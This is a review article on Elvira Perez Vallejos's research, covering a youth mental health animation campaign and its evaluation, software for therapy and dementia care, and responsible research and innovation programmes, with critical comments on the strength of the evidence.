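What's Up With Everyone is a mental health campaign of five short animated films for people aged 17 to 21. The Arts and Humanities Research Council commissioned it, and Aardman Animations, the studio behind Wallace and Gromit, produced the films. Paul Crawford, a professor of health humanities at Nottingham, led the work with support from Perez Vallejos and the research fellow Sachiyo Ito-Jaeger, according to the Institute of Mental Health's *What's Up With Everyone?* (2022). Perez Vallejos's Digital Futures Group profile lists it among the work she is most proud of.

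Ito-Jaeger, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2022) describe in *What's Up With Everyone?* how the films were developed. Nine young people chose the subjects: loneliness and isolation, perfectionism, competitiveness, social media, and independence. Another 40 confirmed the choice and helped invent the characters and settings, in workshops with Aardman's production team and a clinical professional. Five of the 40 then formed an inner group that met the production team more often and commented on the final films. Each script went through 18 to 21 versions, and young people voiced the main characters.

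The participants clearly had real influence on the films, but the researchers chose the inner group partly for how engaged its members had been, so the keenest participants had the most say.

The campaign began in February 2021 and reached more than 17 million people in four months. "Reach" usually means that a post appeared on someone's screen, whether or not they watched it. The films had about 638,000 views in the same period, which is a better guide to how many people watched, though some may have watched more than once.

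Perez Vallejos co-authored *What's up with everyone?* (Curran, Ito-Jaeger and colleagues, 2023), which tested the five films on 71 people aged 17 to 22. Participants answered questions online, watched all the films and answered the same questions again.

| Measure | Scale | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to seek psychological help | 1 to 4 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Reluctance to seek help | 1 to 5 | 2.33 | 2.18 |
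| Stigma towards depression | 1 to 4 | 1.49 | 1.36 |

All three changes were statistically significant but small. Participants also rated how the films had affected them, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better. Average ratings ranged from 4.77 for knowledge of mental health to 5.28 for confidence in helping others.

The study had no comparison group, and the whole session took about half an hour. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Stigma was also low at the start, so the results are weak evidence about people with harsher views. Curran and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow participants up, so they could not tell whether anyone later sought help.

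Ito-Jaeger and her colleagues showed the films to 39 other people in seven youth juries on Zoom. One of the two moderators had long experience of the method and was probably Perez Vallejos. Jurors found the films relatable, and many thought they would reduce stigma by showing that other people have the same worries. They asked for subtitles, an easier way to reach the campaign's website and more information about getting help. The last request matters for the survey result because a person can become more willing to seek help and still not know where to go.

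The team also ran six focus groups on whether young people trusted the co-designed campaign's website. Participants liked its design and found it relatable, but its privacy policy and cookie settings, the kind of small print that had annoyed the UnBias jurors, made them trust it less.

### Software for therapists and patients

Digital mental health products often have to satisfy people who want different things. For example, a patient may want to keep a mood diary private, while the therapist wants to read it and a manager wants statistics from it. Perez Vallejos, Nilsson and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling multi-stakeholder perspectives in digital mental healthcare*, proposed a framework for working through such conflicts. Michael Craven and Peer-Olaf Siebers, both at Nottingham, were co-authors.

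The framework draws on established software engineering methods for recording what each user needs, and on agent-based social simulation, in which a computer models many individuals who follow their own rules and react to one another. Designers of the mood diary could simulate what happens if therapists gain access and some patients respond by writing less. The framework was the main result. It can help designers find conflicts between users' needs early, but somebody still has to decide whose needs come first.

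Perez Vallejos also worked on software that rates therapy sessions. Therapists differ in how much they help their patients, and they do not reliably improve with experience alone. Feedback on recorded sessions might help, but scoring sessions by hand is too slow and costly for routine use. Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2022), in *Developing an Automated Assessment of In-session Patient Activation for Psychological Therapy*, tested whether a computer could do the scoring. Sam Malins, who led the study, works at the mental health trust in Nottinghamshire.

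The program copies a manual scale for "patient activation", or how confident and able patients feel in managing their own health. Trained raters assign each turn of speech a topic, such as action planning, and score the exchange from −2 to +2. An exchange in which a patient proudly volunteers that she coped well with a panic attack would score +2, while an argument in which the patient has stopped engaging would score −2.

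The researchers had 128 recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with 53 patients who had severe anxiety about their health and had all consented to the recordings. Before the researchers trained the program, a group that included service users, therapists, linguists and AI ethics researchers suggested features of language that might distinguish high activation from low. Therapists have a better chance of understanding a score based on these features than one based on patterns the program found itself.

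The program learned from 98 sessions, and the team tested it on the other 30. The better of two models agreed with the human raters 81% of the time on whether an exchange showed high activation. When it marked an exchange as high, it was right 87% of the time, but it missed a quarter of the exchanges the raters had marked as high.

These results are promising for a first version. But only four therapists delivered the treatment, so the program may do worse with therapists whose styles differ from theirs. The study also measured the program's agreement with raters, and did not test whether automated feedback improves therapists' skills. Perez Vallejos was one of 13 authors, and her background suggests she contributed mainly to the ethics and user involvement.

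### The Memory Machine

The Memory Machine (MeMa) puts a person's photographs, videos and music on a timeline with public material. A woman with dementia might see her wedding photograph beside a song from the same year, which could prompt her to talk about the day. Horizon's *Memory Machine* sets out the original plan to hold focus groups, try simple prototypes and then build a working version for tablets. The team intended to test it with the general public and dementia carers.

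Perez Vallejos led the next stage, MeMa 2.0. By then the team wanted to build a physical machine, but because of pandemic restrictions they made an app instead and met users online, according to Horizon's *Memory Machine (MeMa) 3.0*. In one workshop, participants turned a memory into a gift by adding music, pictures and text. Many welcomed the chance to pass memories on to people they loved, and the exercise brought up regret and loss as well as joy.

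Some participants worried little about privacy at first, because the app seemed like a photograph album. They became more concerned as the number of memories grew and when the discussion turned to cloud storage. The team still faced difficult legal questions, such as who owns the memories after a death and whether users should name a trusted relative before their own memory declines.

This was useful for the design, but it does not establish that the app helps people with dementia. The team left testing in care settings for MeMa 3.0. The questions about ownership after death come up again in Perez Vallejos's current work on griefbots.

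### Her views on AI in mental healthcare

Perez Vallejos set out her views in *Digital technology will transform the role of NHS clinical staff* in 2018, after a workshop for the Topol review, which looked at how to prepare NHS staff for digital technology. She expected clinicians to need basic statistics to understand the output of mental health algorithms, and thought data analysts might routinely work beside them.

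She was surprised to learn how much NHS trusts pay for software licences, and argued that software developed in-house or with public money should be free for the whole NHS to use. She also wanted more research on how people relate to chatbots, avatars and robots that support or monitor their mental health, and suggested that younger and older people might differ in how much they trust such machines. She wrote this several years before AI chatbots came into wide use.

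Her boldest suggestion was that digital technology could "revolutionise psychiatric diagnosis". People at the workshop had argued that distress is more fluid than the fixed categories in the main American diagnostic manual, which they thought the pharmaceutical industry had influenced. Daily phone data could track changes that doctors miss in a single appointment. But doctors would still have to decide which changes count as illness, and fixed categories help them choose treatments and compare the results of trials. The blog contains no evidence that digital methods diagnose people more accurately.

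In 2018 she already wanted data ethics and RRI to drive new technology, and her general position seems to have changed little since. Her later statements, on griefbots and on AI as a support for human care, are more specific. She has no known public statement on extreme risks from AI.

### hoRRIzon and the TAS Hub

Perez Vallejos was the TAS Hub's director for RRI, but other people led much of the work. Alan Chamberlain and Chris Greenhalgh ran the project that helped researchers across the TAS network practise RRI, according to Horizon's *TAS RRI*. Her own contribution is clearest in hoRRIzon, a study of RRI among computing researchers.

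Perez Vallejos was principal investigator of hoRRIzon from April 2021 to March 2022, according to Horizon's *hoRRIzon*. Her team worked with ORBIT, an organisation that promotes responsible research and innovation (RRI) in computing. The team explained in Horizon's *Move fast and break things* that many researchers found RRI vague and confused it with ordinary research ethics.

Portillo, Craigon and colleagues, including Perez Vallejos, interviewed researchers, support staff and outside partners, and worked closely with two research projects, for *Supporting Responsible Research and Innovation within a University-based digital research programme* (2022). They report that existing tools for responsible research and innovation (RRI) were useful but depended on experienced staff to guide the discussion. Many projects were also short, which made it hard to find time for RRI. They wanted universities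 and funders to reward RRI and to create proper careers for people who specialise in it.

The next phase, hoRRIzon 2.0, introduced RRI earlier, when teams had yet to apply for funding and could still change their plans easily. Researchers now had a session on RRI while they were still developing an idea, and the internal proposal form included questions about it, according to Horizon's *hoRRIzon 2.0*.

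Drawing on the interviews and the two projects, Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Implementing responsible innovation* that research programmes, which sit between single projects and whole universities, are a neglected but crucial place for RRI. A programme can keep its specialist staff and tools when a one-year project ends, and its staff know their field better than a central university office does. This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they belonged to the programme they were studying and wanted to strengthen RRI there. Independent researchers would need to check whether other programmes have the same effect.

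### How the RRI cards work

The hoRRIzon team also produced a deck of cards that takes a research group through RRI in less than an hour, and Perez Vallejos is listed as one of its creators. *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2023) explains how the deck works.

The deck combines the four steps of RRI (anticipate, reflect, engage and act) with four aspects of a project (purpose, process, people and product), giving 16 combinations. The first public deck had 18 cards because the designers split two of the combinations to stop users from neglecting part of them. Each card has a title, some questions and a few possible actions.

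Suppose a group is planning a memory app for people with dementia and picks up the card called "Sustainable", which covers anticipation and the product. Someone asks what will happen to the families' photographs when the grant runs out. Nobody has thought about it, so the group decides to add a button that lets families download everything. They then turn to "Science Education" and agree that a school visit would be nice but can wait. Five extra cards headed "Can you agree?" help them prioritise these tasks. They finish with a short to-do list, ideally with a name beside each item.

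The team tried the deck in twelve sessions with an average of 14 people each. Postgraduate computing students used it to plan their doctoral projects, and many noticed issues they had missed. Other users thought cards such as "Training" and "Open Science" stated the obvious. Later versions have 16 core cards and instructions, so groups can use the deck without a facilitator.

By the end of the project's third phase, Horizon had distributed more than 300 printed decks and people had used the cards at more than 50 events, according to Horizon's *HoRRIzon 3.0*. The cards are evidently popular and easy to use. It is harder to say whether they lead to better research, because most of the feedback describes the discussion and not what the projects did afterwards.

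Perez Vallejos also wrote the EduRRI Toolkit (2024) with Efpraxia Zamani and Anna-Maria Piskopani. It teaches responsible research and innovation (RRI) through two short stories about fictional technologies, which readers discuss and criticise. Three focus groups of doctoral students and researchers found this an engaging way to learn.

### The special issue and the Equities Pillar

As a guest editor of the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, Perez Vallejos tried to collect evidence of RRI in practice. The call for papers, Connected Everything's *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), asked for real cases, including unsuccessful ones, and ruled out purely hypothetical discussion. This rule was sensible because the field had plenty of principles but few reports of what happened when people applied them.

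Perez Vallejos and colleagues summarise the issue's twelve papers in their editorial. One paper described how researchers changed a questionnaire so that people could describe their own gender and ethnicity instead of ticking "other". Another concerned military software for identifying people and objects that soldiers must not target. A third described online workshops in which patients and therapists criticised the therapy-rating tool, and its developers used the criticism to refine the design.

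The editors praise the papers warmly, but they had been involved in some of the work themselves. Perez Vallejos had helped to develop the therapy tool, and she and her fellow editor Liz Dowthwaite had co-written the hoRRIzon paper, which also appeared in the issue.

At RAi UK she chairs the Equities Pillar, which covers equality, diversity and inclusion as well as RRI. The programme has £31 million over five years and awards research grants, according to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*. The University of Southampton leads it.

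RAi UK has adopted guiding principles such as accessibility and "equality of voice", published in its *EDI Toolkit*. It has also promised a code of conduct, guidelines for online meetings and checks on the diversity of its teams. More unusually, it has committed to noticing when colleagues withdraw from the programme and acting on it. This could reveal problems that don't show up in recruitment figures, since a team can look diverse even when some of its members have stopped taking part.

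In November 2025 the pillar ran a workshop in Manchester, described in RAi UK's *RRI and EDI into practice*. Early-career researchers from eight projects explained how their teams had approached RRI or equality, what difficulties they had met and how they had responded.

### The risk that RRI becomes a formality

Most of the hoRRIzon participants feared that compulsory RRI would become a tick-box exercise, according to Horizon's *Responsible Research and Innovation*. The European Union's experience gives this worry some support. Its Horizon 2020 research programme was meant to include RRI in every field, but *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020* (Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues, 2022) reports that uptake was limited. The next programme put much less emphasis on RRI.

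Horizon and the TAS programme both made RRI a compulsory part of research proposals. In a later survey and workshop, researchers said this requirement had helped make RRI a normal part of planning. But some did not know what support was available, and others thought the material had little to do with their work. The requirement seems to have got people to consider RRI without ensuring that they did it well.

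Perez Vallejos and her fellow editors reply that RRI is "not a one-time tick box" but a continuing effort and a way of thinking. This describes good RRI, but a sceptic could still doubt that most teams work that way. The hoRRIzon recommendations are a more practical answer, because experienced facilitators and protected time would make it harder to treat RRI as a formality.

The editors also admit that nobody has settled whether RRI can be monitored or how to measure its effect on research. One simple check would be to ask each team, at the end of a project, which decisions it had changed because of RRI, and compare the answer with the original proposal. The team that rewrote its questionnaire would have a clear change to report.
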